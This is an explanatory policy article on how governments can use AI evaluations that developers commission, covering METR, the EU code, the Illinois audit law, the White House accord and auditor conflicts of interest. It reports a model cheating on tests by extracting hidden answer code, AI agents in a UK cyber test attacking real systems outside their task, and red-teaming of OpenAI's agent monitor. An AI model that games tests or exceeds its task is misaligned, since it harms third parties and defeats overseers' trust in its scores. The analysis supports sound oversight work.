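# Government reliance on AI evaluations commissioned by developers

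## What commissioned evaluations are and what relying on them means

A commissioned evaluation is a test of an AI model, or a review of the case for its safety, that an outside organisation carries out under an agreement with the model's developer. The developer pays for the work, grants access that the public does not have, or both. The models are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the tests concern severe harm, for instance whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or could break into computer networks on its own. Developers often summarise the results in a system card, the document they publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks.

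Officials may also read system cards when deciding whether a ministry may use a model, or whether a new release calls for a warning to power companies. A card may report that an outside evaluator tested the model and found no dangerous level of some ability. The official can act on that account, ask the government's own testers to repeat the work, or discount it as something the developer arranged. Each choice has drawbacks, and choosing well takes some knowledge of how the account came about.

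The practice is only a few years old. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, said in 2024 that its early work in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations, and that nobody should consider it an audit. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, without the access a proper evaluation needs or the right to tell outsiders what it found.

Most of this work still falls short of what the word "audit" implies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses the word for a systematic examination, with deep access to non-public information, that checks a developer's claims and measures its practices against set standards. The paper says that under current arrangements, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

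### From agreement to system card

For example, METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, started with a standard non-disclosure agreement. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also require evaluators to get the company's written approval before they publish. According to METR (2026), only its researchers directly involved in an evaluation know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a codename.

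OpenAI then gave METR access to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Finally, OpenAI provided a setup guide for the software that lets the model work as a coding agent, and its updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR ran its standard set of software tasks to estimate the model's "time horizon," the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure, as METR usually does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as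 success gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range the task set can measure reliably. Excluding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR regarded none of these numbers as a robust measurement.

METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the finding most useful to a government depended partly on the developer's own numbers.

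OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's text before publication. METR reports an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change any conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. However, METR says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It cautions readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

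OpenAI regularly summarizes outside evaluations in its system cards, which come at the end of the process, and some evaluators also publish a fuller account of their own. A paragraph in a card can say whether a model reached a threshold, but it has much less room for three incompatible estimates and an explanation of why the evaluator trusted none of them. An official who has only the card should therefore look for the evaluator's own text first.

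### Own tests, method reviews and expert probing

OpenAI uses the term "external testing" for several kinds of work whose value as evidence differs considerably. It distinguishes tests that evaluators design and run themselves, reviews of the company's own methods, and probing by subject-matter experts. The time-horizon test of GPT-5.6 Sol was of the first kind, because METR chose the tasks, ran them and decided how to score them.

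OpenAI asked for a review of its methods when it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download. A malicious user might retrain the model into something more dangerous, so OpenAI's staff did that retraining themselves to estimate the worst case. Outside evaluators, including METR, examined the procedure and the results over several weeks. Their recommendations changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the rest. OpenAI said it did not ask outsiders to repeat the experiment because few organisations beyond the large AI companies have the equipment and expertise. That is a fair reason, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, concedes in its guidance that a methodology review cannot catch implementation errors that show up only when somebody runs the test.

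OpenAI used expert probing before it launched ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It invited biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request. The specialists scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Informed opinions like these can reveal what a fixed set of questions misses. But OpenAI chose the panel, collected the scores and used them as evidence in its own assessment, so the finding was still the developer's.

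The Frontier Model Forum sorts the same activities by purpose. Outsiders may confirm a developer's work, test its claims by different methods, or supplement its staff where it lacks people or knowledge. The Forum says supplementary work is less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised assessments or adding capacity. Expert probing often seems closest to supplementary work, and a government that counts it as an outside check on the developer misunderstands its purpose.

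### The evaluators

Four outside evaluators appear repeatedly in OpenAI's account. METR focuses on what AI agents can do unaided and whether their developers could lose control of them. It lists 25 technical staff and is funded mainly by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from its overseers. SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of knowledge relevant to dangerous viruses, and Irregular tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

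These organisations can also test a model without its developer's help once it is on the market, but testing a closed model before release requires the developer's invitation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen of METR's model evaluations and labels each by whether the developer was involved. Twelve were partnerships with a developer. The other three all concerned models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their weights.

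The UK's AI Security Institute, which reports more than 100 technical staff, is the strongest government evaluator. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems. The European Commission's AI Office buys some of its expertise from outside, and METR has a contract to advise it on assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI.

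### Why a government would use someone else's finding

The plainest reason is a lack of money and staff. The think tank IFP costed the tasks CAISSI has been given and estimated that a minimal version of the centre, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. CAISSI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), planned in June 2026 to raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in the 2027 fiscal year, just above IFP's lower estimate. Meanwhile, the centre still writes guidance for others. In late November it asked for comments on a draft about how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

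A well-funded evaluator may still get a model late. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company hand one over. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that the White House asked developers in September 2026 to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the institute allowed one to two weeks for a standard test and several weeks for a thorough one, so a 17-day delay could use up all the time set aside for a standard test.

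Specialists are scarce, and a small agency can't employ one for every hazard. Judging whether a chemical synthesis route would work, for example, takes a chemist. CAISSI has turned to a private firm for such expertise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a Scale AI test that should help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. Separate evaluations also duplicate work. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible shared assessments would spare agencies and businesses from each trying to evaluate the same frontier system alone.

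Outside evaluations are not a full substitute for a government's own. A state evaluator can use secret intelligence about who is trying to build what, which the AI Security Institute counts among its strengths. A nonprofit testing whether a model can help someone make nerve agents has to guess at some of this information. A government therefore has more reason to rely on an outside finding about a model's general software skill than on one about a threat its own agencies know more about.

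### Reliance, independence and objectivity

Reliance means using someone else's finding in one's own decision in place of some or all of one's own testing. An official who cancels a planned virology test because SecureBio has already run one is relying on SecureBio's results, but just reading the results is not reliance. Reliance comes in degrees, since the official might instead only shorten the test or test something else first.

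An evaluator is independent if no interests or pressures could sway their judgement. Outsiders can learn a good deal about this from contracts, accounts and career histories. A judgement is objective if the evaluator reached the finding that the evidence supports, whoever commissioned the work. Outsiders can rarely observe objectivity directly, so they take independence as a sign of it. The sign is useful but imperfect, because an evaluator with a stake in the result can still be objective and an independent one can fail to be.

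An evaluator that depends on a developer can still report accurate findings. In October 2026, METR records, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on three weeks of attacks on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. They found a number of new vulnerabilities. Such testing requires OpenAI's consent, which METR has good reason to want again. But OpenAI's engineers can check for themselves whether an agent can evade the monitor in a given way, and the result doesn't depend on the tester's relationship with the company. METR's dependence on OpenAI is therefore a reason to ask what the two testers might have left out, but not a reason to doubt the vulnerabilities they reported.

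The opposite case comes from a public body, Britain's AI Security Institute. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that staff had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have, and that in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October. This was a mistake about how to run a test safely, and does not show that any published finding was false. Still, it was a serious misjudgement by a government evaluator about a matter within its own control.

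Public bodies are not perfectly independent either. The British institute employs many former staff of the companies it tests (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The Star, 2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and ABC News reports that critics fear CAISI's findings could be softened to suit the industry.

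### The argument against relying, premise by premise

People often express the worry about commissioned evaluations loosely, as suspicion of anyone who works with the companies. A stricter version follows.

A government that relies on a finding instead of running its own test needs one that would have been the same no matter who commissioned the evaluation.

Premise 2: Developers hold levers over outside evaluators. They may pay the fee, they grant the access, and they can hold up publication.

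Premise 3: Such levers can change what an evaluator concludes, or how much of it readers get to see.

Conclusion: A commissioned finding may not be the finding that the government needs.

Premise 1 is too strong as it stands. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic would presumably have preferred a more favorable review, so any influence it had on METR worked against that finding. A government can therefore accept the criticism almost as written, even if METR would have criticized another client more harshly. The premise applies fully to reassuring findings, which are also the ones that tempt a government to skip a test.

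Few people would dispute Premise 2, since the developers' own documents establish most of it, but it supports the argument more strongly in some cases than in others. For example, METR takes no fee, and OpenAI states that no payment to an evaluator depends on the results.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is not proved by showing that developers have leverage over evaluators. METR says that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol text did not change its conclusions. But leverage can influence an evaluator even if no company makes a threat. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of several companies, acknowledges that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the design of the exercise. One result was a "silent exit" option for participants. How often such accommodation affects the findings themselves,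 and by how much, are empirical questions that the argument alone cannot settle.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is qualified by "may", so it gives a government reason to check a finding before using it, not to reject it. Governments have good reason to use these findings, because the realistic alternatives are often the developer's word alone, a hurried test by an understaffed agency, or no test at all. Outside evaluators can see things that a government may not, such as raw chains of thought and internal monitoring systems, and they have used that access to find faults. A government that rejected every finding obtained with a developer's cooperation would have had to reject the monitoring vulnerabilities too. It would also have to doubt its own testers if they cannot compel access, because Premise 2 would apply to them as well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the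 British institute relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

A commissioned report can mislead through swayed judgement, missing information or selective disclosure. An evaluator's judgement is swayed when it hopes to be invited back and so interprets ambiguous evidence in the developer's favour. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, which left a lot of room for a favourable interpretation. Nothing suggests that METR took advantage of this, but with evidence this ambiguous, an outsider would have trouble telling.

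Even an honest evaluator can miss information, because it can't weigh documents it was never given. The Anthropic report that METR criticised relied heavily on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, none of which were public. METR had received some of this material through other collaborations, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out of the report.

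Under selective disclosure, readers see only part of an evaluation, even if the evaluator saw everything and judged it well. The public version of METR's pilot report leaves out some details that supported its main claims, and the text does not mark every cut.

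## Which laws and agreements call for outside evaluators

An official who wants to see what a published report leaves out needs a legal right to it or a promise from the developer, and these vary widely by place. A European code commits developers to outside tests of their models. From 2028, Illinois will require an outside audit of the developer's compliance, but not of the model. California and New York only require developers to disclose what part outside evaluators played. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026.

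### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explains how developers can meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, so its commitments apply only to companies that sign it.

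Appendix 3.5 of the Code commits signatories to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the hazard and experience of testing models, and they must agree to protect confidential information. The developer must give them the access, time and resources that the Code prescribes for any team that tests the model. Where appropriate, that includes the raw chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, two to four times what the British institute allowed for a standard test. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, which makes it harder for the company to learn the questions and train a model to pass.

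Under the Code, an independent evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and must be free of its control in reaching conclusions. A university laboratory that earns 2% of its income from a developer presumably passes, and a firm that earns half of its income that way presumably fails, but the Code sets no threshold. Access is a worse problem, because even METR, which takes no fee, needs developers' cooperation. Counting that need as operational dependence would disqualify almost every experienced evaluator of closed models, but not counting it would leave out one of the main ways developers can influence evaluators.

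A signatory can skip the outside test in two situations, one of which is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) paraphrases this as a model "already proven comparably safe", but the developer makes the comparison itself. It must foresee no materially different route to harm, find that the new model doesn't score higher on relevant benchmarks, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. It may disregard minor gains in ability. The exemption probably applies mostly to smaller or cheaper models, since a new flagship normally outscores its predecessor.

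The other situation is a failed search, in which a developer looks early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer may then go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators are scarce enough that some such exception seems necessary. However, the appendix does not address evaluators who decline the work because of the contract, for example because the developer insists on approving the text. On a literal reading, a developer could offer unattractive publication terms, fail to find anyone, and be excused.

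Before release, the developer sends the EU AI Office a Model Report, which should cover external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The developer must take corrective action if it judges the risks unacceptable, but Appendix 3.5 gives the outside evaluator no veto. If the developer proceeds despite an adverse finding, the regulator receives the finding together with the developer's reasons.

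### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require an outside evaluation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these two laws and the newer Illinois law as versions of one template, under which developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents.

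Under this template, developers must disclose how outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 requires large developers to state the role that outside evaluators played in assessing a model. The Illinois version requires a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which a developer can put in a system card. A developer that used no outside evaluators complies by saying so. Developers that did use them don't have to attach the evaluator's report, describe the contract or mention what the evaluator could not see, so a single paragraph in a system card may be enough to comply.

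New York's RAISE Act originally required audits, but the requirement was dropped during months of negotiation with heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). An official who remembers the bill from its early press coverage may expect audits that the enacted law does not require.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois kept an audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit duty starts only on 1 January 2028. Officials therefore have no audits required by the law to rely on yet.

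Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the duty to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with fewer operations is not a frontier model under the Act, however capable it is.

The developer chooses the auditor, hires it every year and pays it. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. It gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. These rules address crude forms of influence, but they do not stop a developer from replacing an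 auditor who was too strict the year before or bar an auditor who helped design the procedures under review. However, the audit report must disclose conflicts of interest among the staff who worked on it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. This requirement improves on METR's pilot report, where readers could not always tell that a passage was missing. The audit provisions entitle the state only to a redacted version, even on request. But the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests,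 so its drafters seem to have expected that officials would sometimes hold one.

An unfavorable audit does not itself trigger a penalty, and the Act does not make a model's release depend on the audit. The Attorney General can sue a developer that skips the audit, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its own framework. An audit that reports serious deviations would give the Attorney General evidence for such a case. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September. A fine of the size the Act allows would therefore matter mainly for the publicity.

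### Compliance audits and model tests

Under the Illinois Act, a third-party auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the framework that the developer wrote for itself. Several summaries mistakenly describe this as an audit of AI models, including the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* and DLA Piper (2026).

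Suppose a framework commits a company to run a virology test before each release and to add safeguards if the model scores above 60%. The auditor can check that staff ran the test, recorded the score and added the safeguards. The company still passes if the test was too easy or the 60% threshold was carelessly chosen. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, and a good auditor may well notice a weak procedure, but the auditor does not have to test the model.

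Conversely, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gave little information about whether OpenAI follows its own procedures when no evaluator is present. An official needs a test of the model to warn power companies about its hacking ability. A compliance audit is more useful to a ministry deciding whether to trust a supplier's promise to report incidents. An official who cancels a virology test because the developer passed its compliance audit is wrongly assuming that the auditor assessed the model's virology abilities.

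For the same reason, the instruments cannot be ranked simply from weak to strong. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents Illinois as going beyond California, New York and parts of the EU's AI Act by moving from developers' own disclosures to independent verification. That is fair for compliance, but on evidence about what a model can do, the European code commits its signatories to more than Illinois will require.

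### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The December announcement lists SpaceX in place of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company sets internal controls on its models, and an internal team checks that they operate as intended. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the controls work. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

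The external layer differs from both the Illinois audit and the European test. The words "auditor or evaluator" allow two kinds of review. One tests whether a control works, which requires trying to defeat it, as the METR and Redwood testers did with OpenAI's monitoring system. In the other, an accounting-style auditor might confirm that the control exists and that staff follow the written procedure.

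The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that followed. Each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

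The companies will hire auditors a month before they must settle the standards that the auditors would presumably check against, and they will write those standards themselves. Few auditors are likely to have finished by the time the board committees meet. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline with an auditor under contract but no audit findings.

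Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a commentary for Fortune, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, give it a narrow scope and receive a favourable report, which customers could mistake for a judgement on the whole system.

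Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring it business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which comes from the audit firm A-LIGN, makes a similar request and is open about wanting a credible market that protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The criticism still holds, because the Illinois Act has at least a basic rule on competence, financial independence and conflicts of interest, which shows that such rules could be written. The commercial interest is more apparent in the remedies, since accreditation and minimum qualifications could suit established assurance firms better than a young nonprofit that knows how to test models. Desai does accept that the work needs expertise in both assurance and model testing.

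The accord's defenders talk mostly about responsibility and trust. Basu reports that Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" and presented the accord as proof that a divided industry could govern itself. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, credited the companies with "accepting responsibility", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that safety earns trust. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

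A stronger argument for a voluntary scheme is that it can start sooner. The accord should put auditors under contract three months after signature, while Illinois's audit duty will start almost eighteen months after signature. No one yet knows what good rules would be, either. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published eleven days before the signing, acknowledges that no standards exist for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report. A statute written now might lock poor guesses into law, whereas companies can revise a voluntary practice after one bad round. The accord also leaves room for later legislation, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". Illinois already allows developers to comply instead with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document if it requires comparable audits. The accord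 would hardly meet that condition, because it imposes no requirements.

Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing a date carries no penalty, but the companies still have reason to comply. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that when the task force began work in October, it told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Political pressure may well get the companies to hire auditors, but it does much less to help an official who receives an audit report in the spring work out how independent the auditor was and what the company left out of scope.

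### The terms side by side

The table gives the terms of each law and agreement. The entries for California and New York are short because neither state's law requires outside evaluation.

| Instrument | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Independence demanded | Who receives the full report | What follows from a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 (voluntary; model test) | The developer | The developer provides access and resources; the appendix sets no rule on fees | No financial, operational or management dependence; freedom from the developer's control | The AI Office receives a Model Report that should cover external evaluations | The developer weighs it and must act if it judges the risk unacceptable |
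| Illinois SB 315 (law; compliance audit from 2028) | The developer | The developer; the fee may not depend on the result | No financial interest in either direction | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy | No automatic penalty; possible fines for the underlying violation |
| California SB 53 (law; disclosure) | The developer, if it uses one | No rule | No rule | No duty to hand it over; the public learns the evaluator's role | No set consequence |
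| New York RAISE Act (law; disclosure) | The developer, if it uses one | No rule | No rule | No duty to hand it over | No set consequence |
| White House accord (voluntary; assessment of controls) | The company | The company hires the auditor; no rule on fees | "Independent", without a definition | The board committee | The committee ensures that the company fixes the problem; no penalty |

Under every law and agreement in the table, the developer picks the evaluator. No government appoints one or draws up a list to choose from. Some regulators outside AI handle this choice differently, and a government could also ask for better terms in its own contracts.

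American federal agencies may have rights that the table does not show. An executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on a separate voluntary framework, under which the government reviews frontier models. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the AI policy advocacy group ARI sent to the president on 9 September, urged the administration to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process. At that time, outsiders could not check whether the framework lets federal reviewers accept an outside evaluator's finding in place of their own test, or whether it entitles them to the evaluator's full report.

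## Who pays the evaluator

Illinois will forbid developers from tying an auditor's fee to the result, and OpenAI already promises not to do so with the evaluators it pays. Such a rule stops a developer from paying extra for a favorable result, but it doesn't address the fees the evaluator hopes to earn from the same developer next year.

### How a fee can sway a finding

Suppose a firm earns 30% of its revenue from one developer, and in an ordinary year has a 10% chance of losing the contract. The firm is about to report that the developer's new model gives dangerous help with viruses, and it expects the report to raise that chance to 30%. The added risk of 20 percentage points gives the report an expected cost of 0.2 × 30%, or 6% of revenue. The firm faces this cost even though nobody has offered a bribe or made a threat, and its fee for the current job is the same whatever it writes.

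The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows which facts an official needs. If the developer supplied 3% of revenue instead of 30%, the expected cost would fall to 0.6% of revenue, which most firms could bear to protect their reputation. The cost rises if a lost client stays away for several years. It also depends on how developers react to unfavorable findings, and outsiders have little evidence about that.

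Competition between evaluators can produce mild findings even if no evaluator changes its standards. If five honest firms use slightly different thresholds for "dangerous", a developer that can choose freely will be tempted to hire the firm with the highest threshold, and the stricter firms will lose business. The official then reads a sincere report from the most lenient firm. That firm felt no pressure to soften its findings, so asking it about pressure would not reveal the problem.

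An evaluator may also sell the developer other services, such as security advice, so that the evaluation is a small part of what the developer pays it. After the Enron scandal, American law severely restricted the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* says this has worked so far, but adds that credit-rating agencies still have a conflict because they earn money from services other than ratings. An evaluator that tests a safeguard it helped design also has a conflict, because a bad result would reflect on its own work.

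An evaluator can be biased without thinking about revenue. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Model evaluation involves many judgments that this bias could affect, such as when the team has tried hard enough to get the model to perform and whether a crashed run counts as a failure. Each decision can be reasonable even if together they favor one result. Even sincere confidence in one's own honesty is therefore weak evidence that an evaluation is impartial.

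### What the evaluators' own rules cover

Apollo Research accepts payment from developers but tries to limit the influence this gives them over its evaluations. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for fair market value and refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. Outside its evaluation contracts, it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer do not work on that developer's evaluation. The ban on outside grants is useful because a developer could otherwise use a grant to reward an evaluator without changing the fee. However, an evaluator could follow all these rules and still earn most of its income from one developer.

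METR accepts no fees and has tightened its rules on donations. *FYI*, a fundraising post from around 2025, said that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR now says it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It also promises to disclose in its company assessments any conflict of interest it could not remove.

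Two public bodies help fund METR. The UK's AI Security Institute is among its listed supporters, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU AI Office. This money gives METR no reason to be lenient with developers. But an official in London or Brussels who cites METR as an outside source should mention that their own government helps fund it.

Free use of models is harder to classify. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside evaluators, and some decline it. It counts both direct payment and help with the cost of using its models, such as credits, as compensation. By that definition METR's free model access is compensation, although METR takes no money. An official who asks only whether the developer paid METR will be told "no" and may not hear about the credits. METR also uses the free access for its own research and engineering, so losing it would affect that work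 as well as evaluations.

An evaluator may not be free to answer questions about its payment. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published define the terms of the agreement as confidential information. Read literally, they would require an evaluator to get OpenAI's permission before telling a ministry what OpenAI paid for the work. OpenAI might well agree, but a ministry official would have to know to ask.

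SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, is a nonprofit whose funders have included the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Irregular, which tests for cyber risks, is a company that announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI. A rule like Apollo's, which removes staff who have a financial interest in a developer, would not cover an investor that owns part of both the evaluator and the developer. That tie can matter even if the investor never interferes with a test, because the evaluator's managers know who owns the company.

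### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A contract that kept an evaluator's funding secret led to a dispute over a mathematics benchmark. In November 2024, the research nonprofit Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems for testing AI models, without saying that OpenAI had paid for the work. The funding became public in December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark for its model o3. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying.

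In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch had made a mistake by not disclosing its partnership with OpenAI sooner. He said the contract had prevented disclosure until about the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the benchmark's problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train models on them.

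Nobody showed that OpenAI broke the agreement or that its money changed the problems. The failure was in not telling people who compared o3's score with those of rival models that OpenAI had commissioned the test and could see many of the answers. Leaving out the access was arguably more serious than leaving out the funding, because a developer can gain more from having the answers than from paying for the test.

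Epoch AI now promises to disclose any industry sponsorship of its research and any agreement that gives a company access to data. Epoch's *Funders* lists OpenAI as a client again in 2026, for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for work on a related set of open problems. It also lists Google DeepMind, for an evaluation of a DeepMind system on FrontierMath. Epoch says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also reports that it holds AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

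The page is better than most. Epoch gives exact amounts for most of the larger donations it received, but it leaves out the most useful number, which is how much each client paid. A reader can see that OpenAI paid Epoch, but not whether the money was 2% of Epoch's income or 40%.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The clearest evidence that paying and choosing one's own auditor can corrupt findings comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year randomised trial covering 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers changed four things:

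1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool.
3. They sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings matched the repeats.

The other plants kept the old system, and towards the end of the trial the researchers also repeated readings at some of them. Auditors there reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

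The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts.

Gujarat's old system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. These rules did not prevent the falsification. Price competition probably made it worse. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors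 can't have taken all the readings they reported.

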